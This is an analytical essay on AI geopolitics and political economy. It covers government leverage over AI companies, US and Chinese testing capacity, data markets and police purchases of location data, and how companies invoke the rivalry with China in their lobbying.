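Local governments have aims of their own, such as growth, jobs and their officials' promotion. When Beijing called for independence in chips, a district of Wuhan backed a company called HSMC that promised a factory worth 128 billion yuan. The company ran out of money, and the district took it over in 2020 before it had made any chips. Local governments also encouraged the building of too many AI data centres, and Chinese media reported in 2025 that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. The provinces were following the central government's call to invest in AI,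 but in July that year Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

### Are AI companies becoming powers of their own?

In *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that governments are losing control to technology companies. He wrote that the largest companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, where they set the rules and governments struggle to keep up. Such companies sometimes make decisions that used to belong to states. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

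The economist Susan Strange expressed a view similar to Bremmer's in the 1990s, when she wrote that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) quotes her, but it also draws on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who show how governments turn companies into instruments of national power. The United States, for example, gained enormous powers of surveillance because so much internet traffic passed through American firms. On this view, a government may leave companies unregulated because their size is useful to it, rather than because it is too weak to regulate them.

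The events of June 2026 support Farrell and Newman more than Bremmer. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, yet it switched off its best product worldwide in response to a single letter. A government can put pressure on a company that has data centres, bank accounts and employees in its country, however large the company is. Musk could turn down Ukraine because Ukraine had no such hold over him. Bremmer's argument therefore applies best to smaller countries, which depend on companies that answer to another country's government. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that month that it would do great damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

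Using the switch also has a drawback for the government that holds it, because every shutdown gives foreign customers another reason to prefer Chinese open-weight models, which have no American off switch. Beijing can't switch off downloaded copies of these models either. By mid-2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 61% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

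Employees can limit what companies and governments do. Reis recalls that in 2018 Google's staff pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage with AI. But the programme continued with other suppliers and later helped choose targets in Iran. A refusal by one company's workers has a lasting effect only if the government cannot find another supplier.

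### Will governments take over?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will not leave superintelligence to private companies. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials will come to see the technology as a matter of national survival. He does not think this requires formal nationalisation. The companies might instead work for the government through contracts and joint ventures, much as defence contractors do.

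US presidents have taken control of private industries before, both with and without authority from Congress. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law that Congress had passed the year before, and the government returned them in 1920. President Truman had no such law when he seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he gave the mills back. A president who wanted to nationalise an AI company against its will would therefore need authority from Congress, unless the courts acted too slowly to stop the takeover.

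A government can gain much of the same control without owning a company, as the United States did in June. It can also buy a stake, as the Trump administration did in August 2025 when it took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. Both governments now use shareholdings and unpublished instructions to companies, so their methods are more alike than their constitutions. The remaining difference is that an American company can sue, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designation. Suing protects a company only if it can survive until the court rules and is willing to anger the government, and Anthropic chose not to sue over Fable.

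Full nationalisation would also be less useful than it sounds. The state could seize the weights and the data centres, but it could not make the researchers stay, and many of them are foreigners. Rozenshtein warns that even export controls covering only the weights would have barred some of the people needed to fix the problems that worried the government. A state project would reduce the competition between developers that helps protect a democracy from capture. Governments do seem to be getting more involved because of the stakes, as Aschenbrenner expects, but so far neither country has needed to own its leading developers to get what it wants from them.

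### What a government would need to understand

A government that can switch a model off may still not know when it should. CAISI, the American testing centre, has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Scott Alexander's lowest estimate for the cost of training a company's next big model is 2,500 times CAISI's budget. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research.

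To judge a case like Fable's, officials would need people who could reproduce a jailbreak within days and try it on competing models. That comparison would have shown whether Fable was unusually dangerous, but the published one came from Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from the answer. The government's testers would also need their own compute. Anthropic has offered to supply it, but that would make them dependent on a company they are supposed to check.

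Access to finished models would not be enough either. The June order ties early access to a planned release, so a developer could use a model internally for months to speed up its research without officials testing it. AI agents are also hard to judge from their results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight and still have made a huge mistake along the way, which evaluators will miss unless they examine every step. Inspectors would therefore need detailed records of what agents do inside the companies and the skill to interpret them.

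China may have an advantage here because people at its state-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build and test large models, which gives the government employees who know how the work is done. It is unclear whether their warnings would reach the leadership.

More expertise would also make a government more capable of misusing AI, so the experts need some independence from the leader as well as from the companies. That independence is becoming harder to maintain in the United States. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the testing centre's staff to report to it informally. Some hope this will bring the centre more money and influence, but critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

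## Do commercial and data questions matter less than who governs?

A government that can command its AI companies may still leave most decisions to their owners. People who think commercial questions matter most believe this is what usually happens. Most people encounter AI as a product or as an employer's tool, and its owner decides what data it collects, who profits from it and whose work it replaces. Warehouse workers in Ohio can vote, unlike those in Guangdong, but software that sets their pace of work puts both groups in much the same position.

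### The case for ownership

Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School made the best-known version of the argument about data in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. She describes how companies such as Google record what people do and use some of that data to improve their services. They use the rest, which she calls behavioural surplus, to predict what people will do next, and sell the predictions to advertisers and others. Predictions are more valuable if they come true, so she argues that the companies also have a reason to steer people's behaviour. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game in which businesses paid to have players directed to their premises.

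Zuboff thinks governments matter too. She argues that the companies escaped regulation partly because American intelligence agencies wanted access to their data after the September 2001 attacks, and that only democratic law can now restrain them. The writer Cory Doctorow replied in 2020 that she takes the companies' boasts about their powers of persuasion too seriously, and that monopoly is the bigger problem. They disagree about the remedy, but both think the way these companies make money does serious harm in countries with free elections.

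The argument about income is newer. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that when companies buy more machines now, they compete for people to run them, so wages rise and workers keep much of the gain. They argue that if AI and robots could do all the work, almost all income would go to their owners. The biggest owners could also save the most, so inequality would keep growing. Trammell and Patel therefore propose steeply progressive taxes on capital, preferably worldwide so that owners cannot avoid them by moving their wealth.

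The poorer half of American households now receives roughly 13% of national income but owns about 2.5% of household wealth. If wages disappeared, all wealth earned the same return, and taxes redistributed nothing, that half would receive about 2.5% of national income. This could happen without a coup or a stolen election. However, the argument assumes that machines can replace nearly all human work, and its remedy is a tax that only governments can impose. Whether a government would impose it depends partly on whether people who no longer earn wages can still put pressure on their rulers.

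### Did data give China the advantage?

Data might also decide which country leads in AI. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google in China and later invested in Chinese start-ups, made this case in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), he says successful AI needs big data, computing power and strong, but not necessarily the very best, engineers. Lee thought that once computing power and engineering reached a certain level, the country with the most data would lead. China had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, and they used their phones more for shopping, eating and travelling. He put Chinese mobile payment spending at 50 times the American figure.

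This was reasonable for the AI of the time, which mostly recognised faces or recommended products, but it fits language models much less well. They learn mainly from public text, which developers in any country can collect, and far more of that text is in English than in Chinese. Even a very large set of restaurant payment records would do little to teach a model to write software.

Research on training language models also suggested that compute was a tighter limit than data. The compute needed to train a model is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers get the best model from a fixed amount of compute if they increase *N* and *D* in proportion, so that both grow with the square root of compute. A developer with 16 times as much compute,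 which is about the American advantage over China, can therefore make good use of four times as much text. A Chinese developer would gain little from a huge store of extra text without the chips to train on it, although it could train a smaller model on more text than the DeepMind finding suggests.

The American export controls of October 2022 then made chips scarce in China. Lee founded a language-model company, 01.AI, in 2023 and stockpiled about 18 months' worth of Nvidia chips before the controls tightened. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been.

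Data may yet become scarce too. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers now have models generate much of their training material, for example by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check, but this also takes compute. Robots are the best remaining case for Lee's argument, because developers can't download the experience of handling a million different objects in a factory, and China installs more than half of the world's industrial robots.

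### When the police supply the data

Lee focused mostly on the data that companies collect from customers. The Chinese state also holds a great deal of data. Li Keqiang said when he was premier that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether access to government data helps firms develop products for ordinary customers.

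The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. A police contract can give a firm access to street video and labelled photographs. One contract from Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The economists could not see how much data each firm received, so they counted the high-resolution cameras the local government had already bought. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture had more cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer.

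Comparing firms that had police contracts with firms that had none would not have isolated the effect of data, because a contract also brings money, reputation and connections. The economists therefore compared how much each firm's output changed after its first data-rich or data-scarce police contract. They allowed for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affected the whole industry. These were the estimated increases in software products after three years:

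| First police contract | Extra commercial products | Extra government products |
|---|---|---|
| Data-scarce | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Data-rich | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Difference | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The difference equals 20.2% of firms' earlier commercial output and 51.9% of their earlier government output. A firm could use an algorithm trained on police video to track shoppers through a store, so work for the police did not reduce commercial work. The firms also wrote more software for storing and managing data, which suggests that they learned from handling such large collections.

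The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts. The result held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out contracts from a firm's home province, where political connections might help most. But the effect did not grow steadily, and after 18 months the difference in commercial products was only about 0.5, too small to distinguish from chance. Apart from a separate check on video software, the study counts products but does not measure their quality. The program that sorted the products by type of customer was right only about 72% of the time.

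This is fairly good evidence that data gave some Chinese firms an advantage in facial recognition, and that the state's demand for surveillance produced part of that advantage. It is weak evidence for Lee's larger claim, because most of the increase also followed data-scarce contracts, and *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* describes institutional and technical obstacles to sharing government data with firms in other sectors. The mechanism also does not require an autocracy. Beraja and colleagues point to an agreement between Amazon and Britain's National Health Service, whose medical records could help the company build commercial products.

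### From a phone app to a police query

In the United States much of the data moves in the opposite direction, from companies to the police. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by a research group at the University of Toronto, describes how a record of someone's location can get there:

1. A weather app asks for the phone's location. Tracking software that the app's developer has built in for another company records the coordinates, the time and the phone's advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the device. If the app shows advertisements, the automatic auction for each one can also send the user's data to dozens or hundreds of bidders.
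2. A data broker buys such records from many apps, or collects them by taking part in the auctions, and sells them on.
3. A surveillance company loads the records into a search tool. One such tool is Webloc, which the American company Penlink sells. According to a leaked sales document from 2021, it covered 500 million devices and received new data every 4 to 24 hours. A 2023 contract document promised three years of past records.
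4. A police analyst draws a boundary on a map, chooses a period and gets a list of the devices that were there.
5. The analyst looks up where one of those devices spends its nights and its working days. This often reveals a home and a workplace, and from them a name.

Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought the system for sex-trafficking investigations, and also used it to monitor protests and to investigate a series of thefts in which thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes were taken. By searching for phones that had been near the thefts, they found the bar where a suspect worked, a former girlfriend and the apartment where one phone kept ending up. Penlink says its suppliers obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive places, but Citizen Lab could not identify those suppliers.

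Police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that such records reveal too much about a person's life. Federal agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not stop them from buying similar data. ODNI (2022), a report by outside advisers to the Director of National Intelligence released in June 2023, explains how far this extends official power. No American government could have forced people to carry tracking devices or keep perfect records of what they read, but consumer technology has had the same effect. The advisers thought the purchases were valuable for intelligence, but they found that the agencies did not fully know what they were buying, and their first recommendation was to catalogue it.

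Some agencies had already limited their own use of personal data. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept location data from American phones in a separate database, and its staff received permission to search it only five times in two and a half years. Such limits matter more now that AI could piece together the movements, purchases and contacts of everyone in a city. That possibility is partly why Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance.

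Immigration enforcement shows how weak voluntary limits can be. A 2023 Department of Homeland Security report found that ICE and other parts of the department had bought phone-location data in ways that broke federal law. ICE said it stopped using such data late that year, but by September 2025 it had bought new licences, worth up to $2.3 million, for Webloc and a companion tool that searches social media. *How ICE Uses AI to Automate Authoritarianism* (Landrum, 2026), an opinion piece by a Minneapolis campaigner, lists other sellers, including Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and utility companies. The FBI buys data too. Its director told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that the purchases had produced valuable intelligence and declined to promise to stop buying location data, according to KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026).

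Regulators have restrained the brokers more than their government customers. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. The settlement stopped them from selling data about visits to places such as clinics and churches, except for national security and law enforcement.

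In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for these purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill. The same month, Congress did bar brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries. Legislators from both parties tried again in 2026. Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches* describes the widest of the new bills, which would require a warrant for data held by any outside company and let people sue officials who ignored the rule. Other legislators hoped to add a ban on purchases to the renewal of Section 702. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that in November more than two dozen advocacy groups were still asking Congress to close the gap.

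The data market therefore gives American agencies a power that voters never approved, and a company that collected less data would protect people from the government as well as from advertisers. But agencies can keep buying the data because Congress has made a political choice not to ban the purchases. In 2025, Montana banned its own police from buying such data without a warrant, under the same U.S. Constitution and with the same companies selling.

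### Privacy, copyright, jobs and market concentration

If the political system were the main influence on how AI affects people commercially, the European Union and the United States should resemble each other and differ from China. If ownership were, a company should treat people in much the same way wherever it operates. Neither holds consistently:

| Matter | Differences among democracies | China compared with them | Better explanation |
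|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy from companies | large | closer to the EU in its written law | specific laws |
| Privacy from the state | moderate | far fewer limits on the state | political system |
| Copyright | large | within the democratic range | specific laws and court rulings |
| Jobs | large | some protection from dismissal, no independent unions | labour law, and the freedom to organise |
| Market concentration | moderate | also a few dominant firms, with faster enforcement | the cost of building AI, and who owns it |

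The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies to have a legal basis for using personal data since 2018. China's 2021 privacy law borrows a good deal from it. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but at least 20 states have their own privacy laws. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes bills that would replace these state laws with a national standard that individuals could not enforce in court. Meta has behaved differently under European and American law. It postponed training its AI on Europeans' public posts for about a year after Irish regulators objected in 2024, and then let Europeans opt out. It gave Americans no similar choice.

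Privacy from the state is more closely tied to the political system, because Europeans and Americans can challenge their governments before independent judges. But privacy laws don't guarantee protection in practice. Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022, even though Citizen Lab considers it unlikely that apps could lawfully supply the data Webloc uses under the GDPR. V-Dem classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy when the purchases began. It is harder to tell whether Europe's stronger democracies use Webloc, since 39 British police forces would neither confirm nor deny holding any information on it.

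Democracies differ most clearly on copyright. Japan has let developers train on copyrighted works since 2019, even for profit, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner. The European Union allows commercial training unless the owner opts out. American judges decide case by case whether training is "fair use". In June 2025 one of them found that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Chinese courts have also ruled against AI companies. In 2024 one in Guangzhou held a service liable for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. A country's copyright law is therefore a better guide to a novelist's rights than whether it holds elections. AI companies also cite the rivalry with China when they lobby on these laws.

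Job protection varies almost as much. Most American employers can dismiss workers to save money with AI and don't have to give a reason. German employers generally have to consult a works council first. Denmark makes dismissal fairly easy, but the share of its economy it spends on retraining people and helping them find work is more than ten times the American share. Chinese courts have protected some workers whose jobs AI took over, which is more than most American workers could expect. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI. They won it through the freedom to organise rather than through elections, and China's political system denies workers that freedom by barring independent unions.

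Economics is the main cause of market concentration. Training a frontier model is very expensive and serving one more customer costs little, so a few big companies have an advantage under any government. Governments differ more in how they deal with those companies. Chinese regulators opened a case against Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, four months later. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024, and in September 2025 obtained an order requiring Google to share some search data. China was much faster, but it moved against Alibaba only after the company's founder had publicly criticised financial regulators.

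The European Union has stricter competition rules for big technology platforms than the United States, but few leading AI developers of its own. It can fine American companies or make them change their products, but it cannot tax most of their profits, and few Europeans own large stakes in them. If income from AI ever replaced most wages, Europeans would depend heavily on companies with mostly American owners, even if their own countries remained democratic.

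## How do companies use the argument about China?

American technology companies have cited the rivalry with China in their lobbying since at least 2017. They have used it to ask for public money, defence contracts and exemptions from state laws. Some have also used it to argue for tighter chip controls, and others for looser ones. An argument can be correct even if the company making it would profit from it.

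### From facial recognition to an "AI war"

According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. This is the earliest company example in Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which covers much of the history. The article's writer also co-wrote *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues.

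In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his prepared notes, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

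Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, published an essay against AI safety regulation in June 2023. He called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The next year his firm paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site said the bill would let China take the lead.

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

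### OpenAI's requests of March 2025

The Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. On 13 March OpenAI (2025) submitted 15 pages that mentioned China more than 30 times and made five groups of requests:

- Federal law should override state rules on frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and offered to share information with the government voluntarily in return for relief from them.
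- Courts and officials should protect developers' ability to train on copyrighted work.
- Export rules should keep chips from China but drop the limits on how much compute friendly countries could buy. OpenAI described the market it had in mind as the whole world except China and its few allies.
- The government should help finance data centres and speed up permits for them, if necessary with a national-security waiver from environmental review.
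- Agencies should buy AI faster. OpenAI complained that federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector.

OpenAI made its boldest claim about copyright, writing that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost the protection of fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The first condition is plausible, since Chinese developers probably can get most of the same text, but the conclusion is too strong. Compute has limited developers more than data has, and American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute for training as Chinese ones. American companies could also pay for licences. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equals about 0.2% of what the big American cloud companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The settlement covered only about half a million pirated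 books, so licences for everything would cost far more, but that expense alone wouldn't mean losing the race.

The administration did not give OpenAI what it wanted on copyright. The Action Plan of July 2025 mentioned intellectual property only once, as something to protect from security risks, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025). Trump repeated the argument the day the plan was released, saying that developers could not pay for every article and that China was not doing so. His officials then said they would leave the matter to the courts.

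### Does the argument change policy?

*When the chips are down* and the Transformer article trace the argument through advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and compare it with China's own plans for AI. The article finds that the rivalry has been used to justify opposite policies: keeping advanced chips from China under President Biden, then deregulating and selling American technology as widely as possible under Trump. The article accepts that some people who make the argument believe it.

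The article traces the October 2022 chip controls partly to a government commission on AI. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, which included many people from industry. In 2021 it called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, later worked on the chip controls at the White House, alongside officials he knew from a Georgetown University think tank.

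This is good evidence that a small group carried the idea into government, but poor evidence of commercial lobbying. Nvidia lost billions of dollars in sales because of the controls, and several of the people behind them had worked on security or catastrophic risk. But Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supported the Georgetown think tank and RAND, also has ties to AI companies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

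Abiri, a law professor in China, is more interested in whether the argument is correct. He read company submissions, speeches, hearings and executive orders, and found in many of them the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a good deal, and finishing first adds more security than hasty releases take away.

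Abiri doubts all three. On one leaderboard, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure. This is fair evidence that leads are short, but a lead of four to eight months would still be valuable to anyone who expects an intelligence explosion. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, so Scott Alexander's estimate that AI safety laws would cause a delay of a few days is more relevant.

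*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines how the argument reaches politicians by analysing the themes of Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses connected light regulation with American values, and several senators then did the same. The witnesses may have influenced the senators, though senators had worried about China long before these hearings. The White House was worried too, and in January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had had with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Companies may have persuaded those officials, or they may have learned which argument the officials already found convincing.

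None of this research shows how much policy would have differed without the companies. To measure that, someone would need to compare similar bills, only some of which had the argument about China used against them, or find officials who changed their minds after hearing it.

Individual campaigns have had mixed results. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, not by how people used them. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned of losing to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

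### Two disputes in 2026

Company lobbying had its most visible effect in May 2026, when Trump cancelled the signing of the first executive order on testing new models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former adviser David Sacks telephoned him. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the order. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

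China may not have been the deciding argument, because Sacks reportedly also objected that a later president might make the tests compulsory. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor credits the lobbyists' success to sympathetic officials in the vice president's office and the National Economic Council. The June order allowed 30 days of testing instead of 90, so the campaign may have saved developers 60 days.

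By September, American politicians were using the argument against some of the companies that had used it, evidently without needing the leading developers' encouragement. Trump used it to reject the slowdown that Amodei had proposed. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

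### What each company stands to gain

The requests that companies attach to the rivalry usually match what they sell:

| Company | What it sells | What it has asked for | Likely gain | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | fewer limits on chip exports | Chinese sales, and developers who stay with its software | small |
| Anthropic | access to its own models | tighter chip controls, action against distillation | weaker Chinese competitors, less competition for chips | friction with Nvidia, its supplier and investor |
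| OpenAI | access to its own models | fair use, relief from state laws, faster permits | lower costs and more government customers | small |
| Meta | advertising, mainly | fewer state AI laws | lower compliance costs | small |
| Palantir and Scale AI | software and data for the military | more defence spending on AI | contracts | small |

Nvidia has the most money directly at stake. In 2025 a licensing requirement on the H20, a chip it had designed for China, led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts. The company also expected to lose $8 billion of sales in one quarter. ByteDance and Alibaba wanted to order 1.12 million H200 chips, which would have been worth about $34 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia's immediate gain from such orders would be smaller than their full value while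 chips are scarce, since it could sell many of the same chips to other buyers.

Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks has made the same case, arguing that Chinese developers will have less reason to build their own chips if they use American ones. The argument depends on China slowing its own chip programme when it can import chips. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, the United States would give up much of its lead in compute by selling chips to China, without keeping China dependent on them.

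Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also told CNN that it "does not matter" whether China or the United States comes first in the AI race. The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* attacks that remark. Huang's view suits his interest in selling chips to both countries, but people who don't sell chips also doubt that AI has a finish line. Anthropic itself says that the word "race" can wrongly suggest one.

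Anthropic's position loses it less business than it may seem to. The company does not sell Claude in China, so it loses no customers when the government blocks chip exports there. Chinese developers sell competing models at low prices, and with fewer chips they could serve fewer customers. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's most valuable product from imitation.

### Do Chinese companies argue the same way?

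There is some evidence that Chinese companies make a similar argument about the United States. Liu Qingfeng heads the speech-recognition company iFlytek and is a member of China's national legislature. In March 2024 he proposed a national plan for AGI that would acknowledge the gap with the United States and concentrate resources on closing it with domestic technology. His company stood to benefit, because the United States had put it on a trade blacklist in 2019 and it was training its models on Huawei's chips.

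It is hard to tell how common such lobbying is, because Chinese companies do most of their persuading in private, whereas American companies testify in public and publish their submissions. Chinese officials certainly use the argument themselves. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the party newspaper *People's Daily* as a commanding height in the competition between major powers, and in April Xi Jinping told the party's leadership to master advanced chips and basic software.

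The rivalry may have softened Chinese regulation too. An early draft of the 2023 rules on generative AI would have required a licence for every service, but the final version dropped this requirement. The regulator kept its political content rules, so Chinese companies could move somewhat faster but still couldn't let their models generate criticism of the party.

### Separating the claim from the motive

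Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. One such case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force, which wanted money for missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet arsenal. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

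However, companies that stand to profit from a warning are sometimes right about the danger. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont publicly supported limits on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. It hoped to profit from substitutes, but the danger was real. Diario TI's *El temor a China limita las propuestas para desacelerar la inteligencia artificial* argues that commercial interests do not prove AI companies' warnings false, but are a reason to ask who defines the risks and who would benefit from the rules.

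One way to judge a company's sincerity is to look at what it has given up for its position. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, and estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It has also kept asking for chip controls since Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. This suggests that Anthropic believes what it says about China, though it does not show that the belief is correct. The other companies in the table have given up much less for their positions.

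Another test is consistency over time, and Huang does poorly on it. Tran (2025) records him saying that China was only "nanoseconds behind" in AI and, in December 2025, that the United States was "generations ahead" in chips. Both statements could be true, since they concern different things, but he asked to sell more chips whichever one he emphasised. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in March 2025 because of China, and by May 2026 it was pushing for state regulation, although China had not fallen far behind in the meantime. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI would hand power to adversaries, but in 2026 he asked for a slowdown. He attributed the change to new evidence about the models, and he supported chip controls throughout.

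Agreement from people with nothing to sell is better evidence that a claim is true, and OpenAI has some on copyright. *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (Sag, 2025), a submission by a law professor at Emory University, also urged the government to protect fair use for the sake of American leadership. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #11*, considered OpenAI's position on fair use defensible, though he scorned its rhetoric about China and would make developers pay creators through compulsory licences. One can therefore accept the legal claim without accepting the prediction that America would lose.

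Executives at leading Chinese developers have said that a shortage of compute could leave them further behind. Their complaints support the claim that chip controls slow China, which the executives would like to be false, and give Washington a reason to keep the controls.

Amodei's warning about AI that improves itself also has support in China. On 14 September 2026 the state-owned *China Daily* called the American executives' proposal self-serving, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. But the same day a Chinese standards body published a framework in which it also warned about AI that improves itself and asked whether people could keep control of AI's speed and direction.

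The claim that safety rules would hand China the lead has the weakest support from people who don't stand to gain from it. Alexander, who has no AI company to protect, estimates that the existing state laws cause a delay of days. The order that Trump withdrew in May 2026 would have delayed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by up to 90 days, and both companies still supported it.
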